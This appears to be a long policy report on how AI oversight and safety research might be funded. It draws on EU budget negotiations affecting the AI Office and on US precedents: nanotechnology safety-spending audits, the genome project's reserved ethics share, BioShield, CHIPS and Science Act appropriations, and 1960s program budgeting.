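In July 2025, the Commission proposed a new seven-year budget of almost €2 trillion. António Costa, who chairs EU leaders' summits, proposed a smaller version on November 21, 2026. Published totals for his plan differ because some use 2025 prices and others probably use current ones. Libnanews' *European Council* gives €1,582.5 billion in 2025 prices and warns against subtracting that from the Commission's figure. Sega's *Дебатите за бюджета на ЕС за 2027 г. приключиха преждевременно* gives about €1.78 trillion. Prompt Media's *Liderii UE nu au ajuns la un acord privind bugetul multianual 2028-2034* (2026) puts the cut at 10.2%.

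Even after the cut, Costa's plan would increase competitiveness funding by 120% compared with 2021–2027. Some of that money could go to AI research and computing. But neither plan's headline figures include a specific amount for AI oversight or safety research, and a larger technology program will not help the Office if the Commission still cannot add staff.

The Commission has asked for 2,500 new posts over the seven-year budget and cited AI as one of the reasons, according to The European Conservative's *European Commission wants to expand Brussels bureaucracy by another 2,500 staff*. The outlet is hostile to the plan, but it also reports resistance from members of the European Parliament's largest group. Nobody has said how many of the posts would go to the AI Office.

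EU leaders discussed Costa's plan on November 26 but did not reach a deal. They will resume talks on December 17 and 18, according to Europa Press' *Los líderes de la UE retomarán en diciembre la negociación del presupuesto* (2026). Some governments want a smaller total, while a large majority oppose cuts to farming and aid for poorer regions. If both groups succeed, the cuts will have to come from the rest of the budget, including competitiveness and administration.

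The leaders want to agree on the budget by the end of 2026 so that the EU can pass the laws for its new spending programs in 2027, according to Fakti's *EU ends Brussels summit without budget deal*. If they take much longer, money for programs could stop in January 2028. The Office is vulnerable to such a gap because the Digital Europe program pays most of the staff the Office has hired from outside.

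### Protection from cuts, and old priorities

Long-term budget ceilings give a new regulator some protection. The Office grew from no staff in early 2024 to about 145 people in two and a half years, without a shutdown or a yearly dispute over whether it should exist. A government that dislikes one of the Office's investigations cannot easily use the budget to punish it, because the ceilings are already fixed and the Office's money is a tiny part of much larger programs.

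But the ceilings do not guarantee the Office any particular sum. The Commission needs yearly approval from Parliament and the Council for additional staff and for the transfers that pay them, so they could refuse to let the Office grow without changing any ceiling. Much of the Office's stability comes from the Commission's willingness to keep finding posts for it.

The ceilings also delayed the Office's growth by tying staff numbers to a plan from 2020. EU leaders can revise a framework before it ends, and they did so in February 2024, when they added money for Ukraine and defense. They could also have added money for AI supervisors, at a tiny fraction of the cost. But all 27 governments must agree to a revision, and they are unlikely to reopen a budget of more than a trillion euros for a small regulator. If they settle the next framework this December, its ceilings will still apply eight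 years later, in 2034.

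## Safety research within the US nanotechnology and human genome programs

Two earlier US programs paid for research on a technology's risks while they developed the technology. Under the National Nanotechnology Initiative, which began in fiscal 2001, each agency decided how much to spend on safety, and officials added up the amounts afterwards. The Human Genome Project, which sequenced human DNA between 1990 and 2003, reserved a fixed share of its budget for research on the ethical, legal and social effects of genetics. Neither program based its safety spending on an estimate of how much research the risks required.

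### An initiative without its own budget

Nanotechnology is the control of matter at a scale of 1 to 100 nanometers. A sheet of paper is about 100,000 nanometers thick. Materials can behave differently at this scale, which makes them useful but their risks hard to predict. Gold, for example, is normally inert but becomes a chemical catalyst, and some particles can get inside living cells.

By the end of 2007, 25 federal agencies took part in the initiative, according to GAO's *Nanotechnology* (2008). Thirteen of them had money for nanotechnology research, about $1.3 billion in fiscal 2006. A subcommittee of the National Science and Technology Council brought the agencies together, and a small coordinating office prepared their joint plans and budget documents. A separate working group of research and regulatory agencies dealt with risks. None of these bodies could order an agency to study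 a particular danger or give it money to do so. The initiative's budget was only the sum of what the agencies chose to spend, as the National Academies' *NNI and the Genesis of the EHS Strategy* explains. (EHS stands for environmental, health and safety.)

The agencies published that sum each year in a crosscut that accompanied the President's budget. From fiscal 2005 they reported safety research separately, counting only projects whose main purpose was to understand and address risks to health or the environment. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, which studies dangers at work, counted all of its nanotechnology research as safety research, and the Environmental Protection Agency counted 82%. NSF counted only 6%, but its nanotechnology budget was so large that this came to $21.0 million, more than half of the safety research total the government reported.

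The reported share rose over the following decade. GAO later put it at about 5% in 2010, and the National Nanotechnology Initiative put it at 7% in the President's 2016 budget.

| Fiscal year | Reported safety research | Share of nanotechnology research | Kind of figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | $37.7 million | 3% | Reported by agencies | GAO |
| 2008 | About $59 million | 4% | Projected | GAO |
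| 2010 | About $90 million | About 5% | Reported by agencies | GAO |
| 2016 | No dollar figure | 7%, or over 10% with related work | President's budget | National Nanotechnology Initiative |

The growth did not depend on a current authorization. The 2003 nanotechnology act authorized funding only through fiscal 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2013), but the agencies kept paying for the work from their regular appropriations. Some of the increase may have come from better counting. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first appeared in the crosscut with a $15 million request for safety work in 2011, according to 2020 Science's *US government kicks nanotechnology safety research up a gear* (2010). Between 2004 and 2007, it had already used its operating funds to run 15 projects on the risks of nanomaterials, none of which counted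 toward the total.

### What GAO found behind the labels

In 2007, GAO began checking whether the projects that agencies reported as safety research really were. It looked at the five agencies responsible for 96% of the reported spending in fiscal 2006. Members of the audit team separately read abstracts, grant applications and other documents for all 119 projects, then discussed the doubtful ones with agency officials and changed some ratings. They concluded that 22 projects were not mainly about risk. Those projects accounted for $6.5 million, or about 18%, of the $37 million the five agencies reported.

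NSF had funded 20 of the 22 projects. Many used nanotechnology to clean up pollution or detect hazards, for example with better water filters. Such work may be valuable, but it does not help a regulator determine whether the particles in a sunscreen are toxic.

Until 2004 the initiative had a category for environmental uses of nanotechnology. When a new system dropped it in 2005, program managers put their existing projects in the category that seemed closest. The agencies also had no guidance on how to divide a project with several purposes. GAO did not describe the resulting errors as deliberate, and some of them made the safety total too low. For example, research on drug delivery at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) produced information on the toxicity of nanomaterials, but NIH counted it elsewhere because its main purpose was medical.

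John Marburger, who directed the White House science office, generally accepted the findings. He replied that people could reasonably disagree about how to classify basic research, and that more detailed instructions would not improve coordination. The health department objected that GAO could have looked harder at whether safety research had enough money. The complaint is fair, because agencies can report their safety spending accurately and still spend far too little.

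When GAO reviewed projects from 2010, it again found that 18% of those reported as safety research were not clearly about risk, and it again blamed a lack of detailed guidance.

Broader definitions gave much higher totals for 2006. In their February 2008 research strategy, the agencies counted $64 million in 246 projects, according to AZoCleantech (2008). That list included measuring instruments and medical applications that the crosscut excluded from its safety category. The Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies' *Federal Nanotech Risk Research Plan Still Comes Up Short* (2008) put the agencies' figure at $68 million and called it inflated, because only 40% of the listed projects were highly relevant to risk.

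### How relabeling can meet a target

Suppose several agencies report $50 million of safety research, but a fifth of it is really something else. The true figure is $40 million.

Suppose their whole research budget is $1 billion and the law requires them to spend 5% of it on safety. They currently report $40 million, which is $10 million short. They could start new projects, or they could reach $50 million without any new research by moving $10 million of existing work on water filters into the safety category. They would also meet the target if their total budget were cut to $800 million and safety spending stayed at $40 million.

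Agencies can misclassify spending without lying. The nanotechnology agencies misclassified nearly a fifth of the money they reported as safety research, even though they had no percentage target to meet. A target would have given them a reason to resolve doubtful cases in their own favor.

### Whether the list of projects was a strategy

The initiative asked the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, to review its 2008 strategy. The review committee decided which elements a research strategy needs and checked the document for each one. AIP lists nine elements, including goals, a road map, an inventory of resources and someone accountable for the results. The committee also heard from companies, unions and consumer groups at public meetings.

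The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Federal Strategy* concluded that the agencies' document was not a strategy. It found that they had mostly compiled their own research agendas, without setting clear goals, estimating the cost or making anyone responsible if the plan failed. The committee thought that agencies in this position tend to ask what research they can do with their existing staff and equipment, when they should ask what research is needed.

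This can leave gaps in research, as GAO's project counts show. Of the 97 projects that GAO accepted as safety research, none dealt mainly with six of the 25 priorities named by the working group on risks, including the public's exposure to nanomaterials from consumer products. Three of the 25 environmental projects addressed the top priority in that field, while 11 addressed the fourth. The agencies had funded this work before the working group published its priorities in August 2007, so they had not ignored the priorities, but the group also had no power to redirect the next year's money.

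GAO's review was more favorable about coordination, which it called generally effective. Agencies issued joint calls for grant proposals and lent each other staff, and regulators learned about research early enough to influence it. Both reviews can be right, because agencies that cooperate well on existing projects may still leave gaps that none of them wants to fund.

The Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies asked Congress to replace the agencies' separate agendas and budgets with a single "top-down, highly focused and fully-funded strategy", according to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Panel Blasts Federal Nanotech Risk Research Strategy* (2008). GAO doubted that this was practical, since federal research money is spread across the budgets of more than 20 agencies. The National Research Council's committee saw a possible conflict of interest in having one initiative both promote nanotechnology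 and assess its dangers. It suggested that Congress consider the precedent of 1974, when it split the Atomic Energy Commission and gave oversight of nuclear safety to a new regulator.

The agencies replied in the National Nanotechnology Initiative's *NNI Response to the National Research Council Review* (January 2009) that they had never meant the document as a detailed plan. They said detailed plans and milestones belong with individual agencies, because Congress gives money and authority to each agency separately. They also disputed five of the committee's claims. In response to the claim that they worked in a "federal vacuum", for example, they listed workshops, a public meeting in January 2007 and two rounds of public comment. They added that an earlier document in the series had reviewed the science.

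These corrections weaken the committee's criticism of how the agencies chose their priorities, but do not address its point about money. The reply named the White House science director as accountable for all federal nanotechnology research, but he did not control the agencies' budgets.

The agencies published a new strategy in 2011 after considering the review and public comments. It added a sixth research field, on computer modeling and shared data, to the original five. The initiative still had no money of its own to fill the gaps. In 2008, the House voted 407 to 6 for a bill that would have made a separate authority within the initiative accountable for safety research, but the Senate did not act on it.

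### The genome project's reserved share

In October 1988, James Watson, who directed the NIH part of the Human Genome Project, said in answer to a reporter's question at a press conference that some of the project's budget would go to studying its effects on society. According to *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022), NIH first reserved 3% of its genome budget for this research and raised the share to 5% in 1991. The Energy Department, the other main US funder, reserved 3% after Senator Al Gore criticized one of its officials at a 1989 hearing because the department had no such fund. In 1993 Congress passed a law requiring NIH to reserve at least 5%.

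By September 1991, NIH had funded 25 research grants and ten conferences. Researchers studied how to keep genetic information private, when doctors should offer genetic tests, and whether insurers and employers would discriminate against people at high risk of disease. The program later funded research centers and trained young scholars. In 2020, 68% of its money went to projects that researchers proposed themselves.

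The Energy Department had spent $18.2 million on its program by the end of fiscal 1999 and eventually closed it. The NIH program still exists. It received $1.57 million in fiscal 1990 and $23.53 million in fiscal 2023, according to ELSIhub's *Connecting with the Ethical, Legal & Social Implications (ELSI) Research Program* (2024). The 5% now applies to the genome institute's budget for outside research, not to spending on its own laboratories.

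The legal minimum has worked much like a fixed share of the institute's budget. From 2018 to 2021, the share stayed between 5.1% and 5.4%. Researchers could count on continued funding, but the amount depended on the size of that budget, not on how many new problems genetics was creating.

Relabeling projects was harder in the human genome program than in the nanotechnology program. NIH set up a dedicated branch that asked for proposals on ethical and legal questions, so it decided each project's purpose before funding it. The nanotechnology agencies often categorized projects after the work had begun.

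### Scholarship and its effect on policy

Critics said the program produced academic work but little policy. A House committee raised this objection in 1992 and recommended a separate advisory commission, funded with part of the grant money. The genome institute's advisers wrote in 2005 that a research grant program could not legally develop national policy recommendations. Other critics doubted that scholars would criticize a project that paid them.

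Watson may have wanted the program's working group to accomplish little. Lori Andrews, a law professor who chaired it, reported him as saying, "I wanted a group that would talk and talk and never get anything done". Her account is secondhand, and she later fell out with NIH, but other observers also thought Watson saw the ethics money as politically necessary to get the genome sequenced.

Defenders of the research can point to its influence on law. Dolan and colleagues credit it with helping to bring about the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008, which restricts how health insurers and employers may use genetic information. They also link recommendations from the program's task force on insurance to a 1996 law that barred insurers from treating a genetic risk alone as an existing illness. When the Supreme Court ruled against Myriad Genetics on gene patents, its evidence included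 a government advisory report that drew on the program's research. The research also improved consent forms for genetic studies and NIH's rules on sharing data. *Genome Project Ethics Office Is Achieving New Prominence In National Policy Debates*, an early press report by Hoke, found that the program's influence on decision-makers was growing.

This evidence shows that the program had some influence, but not how much. Many people campaigned for the 2008 law, which came 18 years after the first grants. At least one author also has an interest in the answer, because they work at a center that the program funds.

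The insurance recommendations came not from an ordinary research grant but from the working group, which could set up task forces and draft policy. Andrews resigned in February 1996, accusing NIH of interfering with the group's budget and public positions. Francis Collins, who had succeeded Watson, denied suppressing the group's opinions but said its autonomy had limits. He and an Energy Department official commissioned an outside evaluation, after which the remaining members resigned. Other advisory committees took over some of the policy work. The grants continued throughout because the law protected 5% of the budget, though it gave recipients no protection from the agency that paid them.

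### What would carry over to AI

Some features of the two programs would suit public AI research. A safety program with its own staff and budget is harder to fill with relabeled projects than a safety column in a cross-agency budget table. A public list of projects lets outsiders check the total, as GAO and the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies did. Dolan and colleagues also recommend that a funder state clearly who is responsible for turning research into policy. For AI, that could be a regulator or a standards body, so university researchers would not have to lobby for their own findings.

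Reserving a share of the public research budget is poorly suited to AI because private companies pay for most frontier AI development. The Human Genome Project was a public program, so 5% of its budget was substantial compared with the work that raised the ethical questions. If a government spent $1 billion a year on AI research and companies spent $100 billion, reserving 5% of the public money for safety would provide $50 million, or about 0.05% of the combined total.

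The effect of calls for AI developers or governments to spend a fixed share on safety also depends on whose budget is counted. For NSF, 5% of the $655.2 million requested for AI research in fiscal 2027 would be about $33 million. For NIST, 5% of its $56.0 million AI program would be $2.8 million. Its center for testing frontier models already receives much more than that, so a 5% rule would require no new spending.

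Public funding also gave nanotechnology and genome researchers access to what they studied. Laboratories could make or buy nanoparticles, and the genome project published its data. Frontier AI models, however, belong to companies that decide who may examine them closely, so a university with a large safety grant may still need a developer's permission to do its research.

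## Multi-year money in Project BioShield and the CHIPS and Science Act

Congress has sometimes provided technology money for several years at once. In 2004 it set aside about $5.6 billion over ten years for Project BioShield, which buys medicines and vaccines against terrorist attacks. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 appropriated about $52.7 billion for semiconductors up front, but it authorized larger budgets for science agencies such as NSF and NIST without appropriating the money. The semiconductor money was available on schedule, while most of the promised growth in science budgets never came. The programs with guaranteed money also had problems. BioShield's first purchase failed completely, and in 2025 the Commerce Department canceled a semiconductor research agreement worth up to $7.4 billion.

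### A buyer for medicines without a market

An anthrax treatment, unlike a heart drug, has almost no customers unless there is an attack, so the government is usually the only serious buyer. A company has to spend years developing the treatment before it learns whether officials still want it and have the money to buy it.

Suppose a company would have to spend $200 million to develop a product that is sure to work, and the government would pay $300 million for it. With a guaranteed sale, the company makes a $100 million profit. If it thinks there is only a 50% chance that Congress will fund the purchase, its expected revenue is $150 million, which is less than its costs, so it will probably work on something else.

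The BioShield law guaranteed a government market for products that companies successfully developed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Project BioShield* (2007). The money was an advance appropriation, so officials could sign a contract for a vaccine that was still years from delivery. The products went into the Strategic National Stockpile, the federal reserve of emergency medicines. The program bought anthrax vaccine and treatments, a botulism antitoxin, a smallpox vaccine and drugs for radiation exposure.

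### The VaxGen contract

After the anthrax attacks of 2001, the government wanted a modern replacement for an anthrax vaccine that dated from the 1950s. In November 2004 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) awarded VaxGen, a small California company, $877.5 million for 75 million doses of a new vaccine, or $11.70 a dose. The contract was the first purchase under BioShield, according to GAO, and it took up nearly a sixth of the ten-year fund.

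VaxGen had three years to deliver the vaccine, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first had to clear for emergency use, according to The Pink Sheet's *Anthrax Vaccine Is HHS' First Contract Award Under Project BioShield*. The company had never successfully produced a drug. It was known for a failed AIDS vaccine and had lost its place on the Nasdaq stock exchange because of accounting and management problems, according to a press report quoted in Crooks and Liars' *HHS cancels contract for anthrax vaccine* (2006).

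HHS also bought the vaccine too early, which GAO's Senate testimony *Project BioShield* (2007) listed among the major causes of the failure. VaxGen was still early in developing it and had not dealt with many critical manufacturing problems. A company can make a promising vaccine in a laboratory and still not know how to produce millions of identical doses that stay effective in storage.

VaxGen's anthrax vaccine had a short shelf life because its active ingredient, a protein, reacted with the aluminum hydroxide added to strengthen the immune response. This was a serious fault in a vaccine that the government planned to keep for years. In March 2006, the company said it had tried different formulations and believed it had fixed the problem, according to *New anthrax vaccine for US stockpile to be delayed*, a report from CIDRAP, an infectious disease center at the University of Minnesota.

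Delays were riskier for VaxGen because HHS would pay only on delivery. This protected taxpayers if the vaccine failed, but VaxGen had to finance the work itself until then. A large drug company could have covered a delay with income from other products, but VaxGen made only the anthrax vaccine. Press reports questioned whether it could survive long enough to fulfill the contract, and GAO warned that a failure would make other biotechnology companies less likely to seek BioShield contracts, CIDRAP noted.

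HHS canceled the contract in December 2006, after VaxGen missed the deadline for starting a human trial (Palmer, 2006, *Government scraps anthrax vaccine contract*). The government did not have to pay for doses it never received, but it had lost two years and had to rely on the older vaccine for years longer than planned.

The government's own planning was also at fault. According to CIDRAP's *GAO critiques anthrax vaccine procurement, management*, the failure cast doubt on the government's ability to specify its requirements in future contracts with drug companies. A secure budget could not correct this problem, and it may even have made the early award easier, because HHS could commit $877.5 million without asking Congress for the money again.

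HHS could have spread the risk by paying several companies for early development and choosing a supplier later. If, for example, it had given three companies $50 million each, and each had an independent 40% chance of producing a usable vaccine, the chance of at least one success would have been 78%. The $150 million would have been 17% of the VaxGen contract, though HHS would still have had to buy the doses and would have lost its payments to companies that failed.

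### The reforms of 2006 and the end of the ten-year fund

On the day HHS canceled the contract, President George W. Bush signed the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act. It created the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), an HHS office that helps companies pay for the expensive stage between early research and a finished product. The law also let HHS pay part of a purchase contract before delivery, as the company met agreed milestones.

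These changes addressed VaxGen's main financial problem. A small company could now receive money during development, and officials could stop paying after a failed milestone. But the government took on more of the risk, because it would not get all its money back if a product failed. A government that promised to buy AI safety research in advance would also have to decide whether to take on this risk. A year after the reform, Gottron (2008) noted in *Project BioShield* that BARDA's effect on development was still uncertain.

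Congress was using part of the fund for other purposes, including earlier stages of drug development. The Congressional Research Service's *Project BioShield* (2011) included whether to continue doing so among its open questions. Congress could redirect the money by passing a new law. BioShield was an easy target because it had to hold large sums for products that were years from completion, and unspent money looks idle to legislators who need to pay for something else.

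The diversions may have been good policy, since a purchase fund is of little use if no company has a product ready to sell. But they weakened the guarantee, because a company without a signed contract could not be sure that the money set aside in 2004 would still be there when its product was ready.

The ten-year fund ended in 2013, and Congress has since financed BioShield through yearly appropriations. Officials can still sign purchase contracts, but a company that started a six-year project in 2015 had to guess what Congress would appropriate in 2021. But yearly funding gives legislators more control over what the government buys and how much it spends replacing expired medicines. Replacement costs continue as long as the government keeps a stockpile, so a ten-year fund could cover only part of them.

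### Money for chips and promises for science

The CHIPS and Science Act provided direct funding for semiconductors. According to a Bipartisan Policy Center summary, the rest of the act was primarily an authorization bill, so its other programs still needed yearly appropriations.

The act's appropriations included $11 billion for semiconductor research and development. Congress made $5 billion available in fiscal 2022, $2 billion in 2023, $1.3 billion in 2024, $1.1 billion in 2025 and $1.6 billion in 2026, according to *The US CHIPS and Science Act of 2022*. The act also guaranteed NSF $200 million over the five years to 2027, which NSF's budget documents list separately from its regular appropriations. It authorized a much larger increase for NSF but did not appropriate the money for it.

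| Fiscal year | NSF: authorized | NSF: requested | NSF: appropriated | Appropriated as a share of authorized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $11.9 billion | $10.5 billion | $9.9 billion | 83% |
| 2024 | $15.6 billion | $11.3 billion | $9.1 billion | 58% |
| 2025 | $16.7 billion | $10.2 billion | $9.1 billion | 54% |
| 2026 | $17.8 billion | $3.9 billion | $8.75 billion | 49% |

The figures come from the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* (2026), except the 2026 appropriation, which is from ASME's *Congress Finalizes Most FY 2026 Appropriations*. The 2023 appropriation includes about $1 billion from a supplemental act. The 2025 figure includes $234 million for research facilities, although President Trump canceled that money because he did not consider it emergency spending.

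Over the four years, NSF received about $25 billion less than the act authorized. Its appropriation fell while its authorization rose by half. President Biden, who had signed the act, shared responsibility with Congress, as he requested only 61% of the authorized amount for 2025.

NSF appropriations had fallen short of authorized levels before. A 2002 law authorized $9.8 billion for NSF in 2007, but Congress appropriated $5.9 billion. Two further laws authorized growth from 2008 to 2013, and appropriations again fell short. After inflation, NSF's 2025 appropriation was only $195 million larger than its 2003 appropriation.

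NIST's funding is harder to compare with its authorization because its appropriations include earmarks, the sums reserved for named outside projects.

| Fiscal year | NIST: appropriated | Earmarks | Left for NIST's own programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $1.63 billion | $395 million | $1.23 billion |
| 2024 | $1.46 billion | $303 million | $1.16 billion |
| 2025 | $1.16 billion | None | $1.16 billion |
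| 2026 | $1.85 billion | At least $405 million | At most $1.44 billion |

The totals for 2023 and 2025 are calculated from the changes that NIST's *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2025* (2024) and MeriTalk reported for later budgets. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2026 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026) lists the earmarks for 2024 and shows that Congress removed them in 2025. The 2026 total comes from the Senate Appropriations Committee.

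The CHIPS and Science Act authorized roughly $1.5 billion for NIST for 2023. NIST received $103 million more than that including earmarks, but 19% less excluding them, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *CHIPS and Science Funding Update*. Excluding earmarks, the House bill for 2024 would have left NIST 18% short of that year's higher authorization, and the Senate bill 24% short, the group calculated in *CHIPS and Science*.

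According to *The Untold Story of the CHIPS and Science Act*, the act authorized a combined $26.8 billion for NSF, NIST and the Energy Department's Office of Science in 2024 and $28.8 billion in 2025, and the gap between authorizations and appropriations grew to more than $8 billion. The $20 million a year for CAISSI in H.R. 9363 would also be an authorization, so Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

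### How the Commerce Department canceled a $7.4 billion agreement

The Biden administration set up the nonprofit Natcast in 2023 to run the National Semiconductor Technology Center, a research partnership between government and industry. Natcast seemed to be in a much stronger position than NSF because the semiconductor money did not depend on yearly appropriations. In January 2025, shortly before President Trump took office, the Commerce Department completed agreements with Natcast worth $6.3 billion and $1.1 billion, according to Manufacturing Dive.

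A former adviser to the department told Zhang (2025), in *Trump Administration Overhauls CHIPS R&D Plans*, that an independent body was created partly to protect long-term research from changes in yearly government funding. Its founders hoped it would eventually support itself. One of their models was imec, a Belgian research center that began in 1984 with only government money and by 2024 received 75% of its budget from industry.

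The agreement required the department to pay Natcast every year and whenever it met certain milestones. It also limited the department's power to end the agreement. But the new administration could delay the work without ending the agreement. Zhang's sources, all anonymous, said the department's leaders withheld approvals from January 2025 on, which delayed new research awards and plans for three major facilities.

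On August 25, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Natcast that the department would no longer honor the agreement. Lutnick (2025) argued that the Biden administration had broken federal law by establishing Natcast. The Government Corporation Control Act bars an agency from creating a corporation to act as an agency unless a law specifically allows it. The Justice Department supported Lutnick in a published opinion, although it acknowledged having "suggested informally" to the previous administration that the plan was legal.

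Lutnick also called Natcast a "slush fund" for Biden loyalists and objected that the agreement would constrain future administrations. The second objection has some merit, because officials completed the agreement in the final days of a presidency, just after voters had elected someone with different plans. But a research center that takes years to build can hardly function if each new administration may cancel its funding. Companies had worked with Natcast for several years, and a former Commerce official told Zhang that many people would now choose not to take part in any replacement.

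Natcast laid off most of its staff, and the department canceled funding for all three facilities. One was a center in Albany, New York, where the government had planned to spend up to $825 million on advanced chip-printing equipment. The Star's *US Commerce voids Biden's $7.4 billion semiconductor research grant deal* (2025) reported that the department and Natcast did not immediately disclose how much of the $7.4 billion they had already spent.

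The department kept the appropriation and changed who would receive it. NIST invited new proposals of at least $10 million each and said it would accept them until September 2029. It told applicants it would act more like a venture capital investor and strongly recommended that they propose a financial return for taxpayers. Two former Commerce officials expected this approach to favor product development at private companies over riskier exploratory research.

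In July 2026 the Department of Commerce signed letters of intent with seven companies for $874 million, including up to $300 million for the chipmaker GlobalFoundries, and planned to take a minority stake in each. In October it signed letters with four more companies for up to $389 million, also in return for shares, according to ExecutiveGov's *Commerce Plans $389M CHIPS R&D Awards for Power Chips*. The letters totaled about $1.26 billion, but the July letters needed further review before the department could make final awards. On November 24 the department finalized an award of up to $38 million to Diraq, a quantum computing company, according to NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS R&D Award with Diraq* (2026).

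The appropriation therefore protected funding for semiconductor research, but not Natcast, the organization meant to carry it out. Congress could have protected Natcast better by creating it in the act or by specifically authorizing the department to create it. That would have removed Lutnick's main legal argument, though a hostile department could still have delayed approvals.

### What two-year budgets change

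A two-year budget, which several US states use, is a more modest way to give agencies some certainty. The Texas legislature, for example, normally meets only in odd-numbered years and passes a two-year budget. Agencies negotiate their budgets half as often, but the second year's budget relies on older forecasts, so the state may have to change its plans when tax revenue falls or costs rise.

Members of Congress have repeatedly proposed two-year federal budgets. Supporters usually want Congress to set the budget in one year and spend the next examining how agencies use the money. In 2018 a joint committee considered a weaker version, in which Congress would set overall budget targets for two years but still pass appropriations every year. The proposal did not get enough votes to leave the committee.

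In February 2018, Congress set overall spending limits for fiscal 2018 and 2019, but it still had to pass the second year's appropriations. A dispute over a border wall held up some of those bills, and parts of the government shut down for 35 days from December 22, 2018.

Two-year appropriations would have prevented that shutdown if Congress had passed them on time. They could also have carried CAISI through the 42-day funding gap of autumn 2025. But a two-year budget for fiscal 2025 and 2026 at the level Congress actually chose would still have given the center only $10 million a year.

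## The planning budget that US agencies tried from 1965 to 1971

In August 1965, President Lyndon Johnson ordered civilian agencies to adopt the Planning, Programming and Budgeting System (PPBS), which the Defense Department already used. Agencies had to state their goals, compare ways of reaching them, and derive each year's budget from a plan covering several years. Supporters of PPBS thought it offered a general way to divide money among agencies with a shared task. BioShield and the CHIPS and Science Act later secured money for longer than a year, but neither offered a general way to divide it. The White House budget office dropped the PPBS requirement in 1971, though the Pentagon kept the system. In 2024 a commission set up by Congress recommended that the Pentagon replace it, largely because it was too slow.

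### From the Pentagon to the civilian agencies

Before 1961, each military service largely planned its own forces. The Air Force could plan bombers and land-based missiles with little regard for the Navy's missile submarines, although all three had the same purpose. Robert McNamara, who became Secretary of Defense in 1961, hired the economist Charles Hitch from the RAND Corporation, a research institute that had developed the new method. Hitch's staff put every service's long-range nuclear weapons into one program and projected the costs several years ahead.

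McNamara's team began work on the defense system in 1961, and the first budget to use it was for fiscal 1963. Accounts date the system's start to either 1961 (Joint Base San Antonio's news site) or 1962–63 (a U.S. Senate document from the late 1960s). The basic idea was older. GAO's *Performance Budgeting* (1997) described an almost 50-year cycle of federal attempts to connect budgets to results.

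In October 1965, the Bureau of the Budget, which became OMB in 1970, told 22 agencies to set up the system and urged 17 others to consider it. The Bureau required agencies to submit memoranda comparing their options, special studies of difficult questions, and a multiyear financial plan. RAND had worked on the method for about a decade before the Pentagon used it, but the civilian agencies had to start within months, and many had few economists.

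### The method, applied to road deaths

Suppose three departments try to prevent deaths on the roads, and each spends $100 million a year on it. Transportation installs crash barriers, Health pays for ambulances, and Justice funds police patrols against drunk driving. In an ordinary budget round, each would start from last year's $100 million and ask for a little more. Under PPBS, officials would instead take these steps:

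1. **State the objective.** The aim is to prevent deaths, which officials can count. Installing 500 miles of barriers is only a means.
2. **Group activities by objective.** Officials treat the three activities as one $300 million program, regardless of which department runs each.
3. **Compare the alternatives.** Analysts estimate that $1 million prevents two deaths if spent on barriers, three on ambulances and five on patrols. The program therefore prevents 1,000 deaths a year. Moving $50 million from barriers to patrols would prevent 150 more at the same total cost, provided the extra patrols work as well as the existing ones.
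4. **Project several years ahead.** The police need time to recruit, so only $30 million can move in the first year.
5. **Derive the yearly budget.** Each department requests the sum that the plan gives it for the coming year.

| Department | Deaths prevented per $1 million | Now | Year 1 | Years 2 to 5, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transportation | 2 | $100 million | $70 million | $50 million |
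| Health | 3 | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| Justice | 5 | $100 million | $130 million | $150 million |
| Deaths prevented per year | | 1,000 | 1,090 | 1,150 |

If the estimates are wrong, the plan could lead to more deaths. Suppose patrols actually prevent one death per $1 million. The program then prevents 600 deaths a year now and would prevent only 550 under the plan, while officials would believe they were saving another 150 lives a year.

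The real system was also less unified than this example. Each agency grouped its own activities, so a program that covered three departments depended on the Budget Bureau to combine its parts.

### What changed in sixteen agencies

In *Implementation and Use of PPB in Sixteen Federal Agencies* (1969), Edwin Harper, Fred Kramer and Andrew Rouse used interviews with officials to compare sixteen domestic agencies and see whether the new analysis affected spending decisions. The analysis had only a limited influence on major decisions, and most agencies planned and budgeted much as they had before 1965. The system made more difference where the head of the agency wanted analysis and used it.

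The interviews took place about three years after Johnson's order, a short time to train analysts and change habits in a large department. They also can't show whether the agencies that used more analysis got better results for the public. Still, the finding that agency heads mattered is important because the paperwork requirements were much the same everywhere.

In 1968 the Budget Bureau had already reduced those requirements by telling agencies to focus their memoranda on major issues instead of covering every program in the same depth. In June 1971, OMB told agencies they no longer had to submit the memoranda, studies and multi-year plans with their budgets. President Nixon made no speech about it, and many outsiders noticed only later that the system had ended.

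### Whether anyone could do the analysis

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought PPBS required knowledge nobody had. To budget by objective, officials have to know which actions cause which results in every important area of policy. In a 1978 article that Acquisition Talk's *Has program budgeting failed the world over?* (2020) quotes, he wrote that this was "beyond individual or collective human capacity".

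In 1966, analysts at the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare compared ways of preventing deaths from disease and road accidents. They estimated that getting more people to wear seat belts would cost about $87 per death prevented, compared with about $22,800 for tuberculosis control. But the seat belt figure depended on how many people a publicity campaign could persuade, and nobody had good evidence on that.

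Leon Robertson and colleagues later tested one kind of campaign in *A Controlled Study of the Effect of Television Messages on Safety Belt Use* (1974). For nine months, one group of cable television households received seat belt advertisements and a comparable group did not. Observers recorded who was wearing a belt on the road and traced the cars to their owners. The advertisements had no measurable effect on belt use. Seat belts saved lives, but the department did not know how to get people to wear them, so it could not know the cost per life saved.

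Wildavsky also thought that program budgeting made mistakes harder to correct. A traditional budget has separate lines for expenses such as staff, maintenance and supplies, so an office can stop testing whether chatbots reveal nuclear secrets and have the same people test whether they help with cyberattacks. If the legislature instead funds the nuclear tests as an objective, the staff may lose their funding when the objective ends, which gives them a reason to defend it after it has stopped being useful.

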